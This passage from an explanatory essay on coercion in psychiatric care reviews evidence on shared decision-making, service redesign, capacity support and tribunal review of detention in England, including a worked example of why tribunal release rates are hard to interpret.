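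Shared decision-making and redesigned services seem to reduce coercion only modestly. *Zero Tolerance for Coercion?* reports that shared decision-making was only weakly associated with fewer compulsory admissions across six trials. In Norway, researchers randomly chose five municipalities to redesign their local mental health services and five to carry on as before. Involuntary admissions fell more in the redesigned services, but *Can primary mental health services impact levels of involuntary admissions?* reports that the advantage didn't last.

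The evidence is thinnest for people like Walter, who can't explain their objections. *Project DECIDE, part II* reports that support has so far improved the understanding of people with Alzheimer's disease without giving them overall capacity to consent. The project planned to test whether 80 people reason better about a decision when they discuss it at home instead of in a clinic. That could matter to an old man whose doctors only see him frightened and in a hospital bed. *Accelerating the development of a psychological intervention to restore treatment decision-making capacity* (Hutton, Kelly and colleagues, 2023) sets out a pilot trial with a similar aim for people with schizophrenia.

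Good support is of little use if nobody offers it. *Transitioning to long-term care for older adults with intellectual disabilities*, which analyses earlier studies, found that relatives or staff had made the decisions about moving. In the study that included the people who moved, they didn't see themselves as decision-makers and went along with other people's advice. They may never have had a real chance to refuse, so the moves could have happened without anyone overriding a refusal.

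### Review by a tribunal

A detained patient in England can ask a tribunal for release. A judge, a doctor and a third member with relevant experience hear the case, and they must release the patient unless the hospital shows that the legal criteria for detention are still met. This answers Lewis's complaint that only the people giving a treatment can decide when it is over, though most hearings end with the patient still detained.

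It is hard to tell from a low release rate whether tribunals protect people. They may release few patients because most detentions are justified, or because panels defer to doctors. Doctors can also discharge patients before the hearing. Suppose that 100 patients apply, doctors discharge 30 of them while they wait, and the tribunal releases 7 of the other 70. The tribunal's release rate is only 10%, but 37 patients have gone home, and doctors may have discharged some of the 30 because a hearing was approaching. To measure the tribunal's effect, researchers would need to know how long similar patients stay in hospital where reviews are rarer or later. England may allow such a comparison when the 2025 Act makes automatic reviews happen earlier.

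A review also can't help someone whose detention ends before the review takes place, as a five-day hold in Pittsburgh usually would. A panel can only apply the criteria it has. Donaldson repeatedly petitioned the courts during his years in hospital, and they turned him down.
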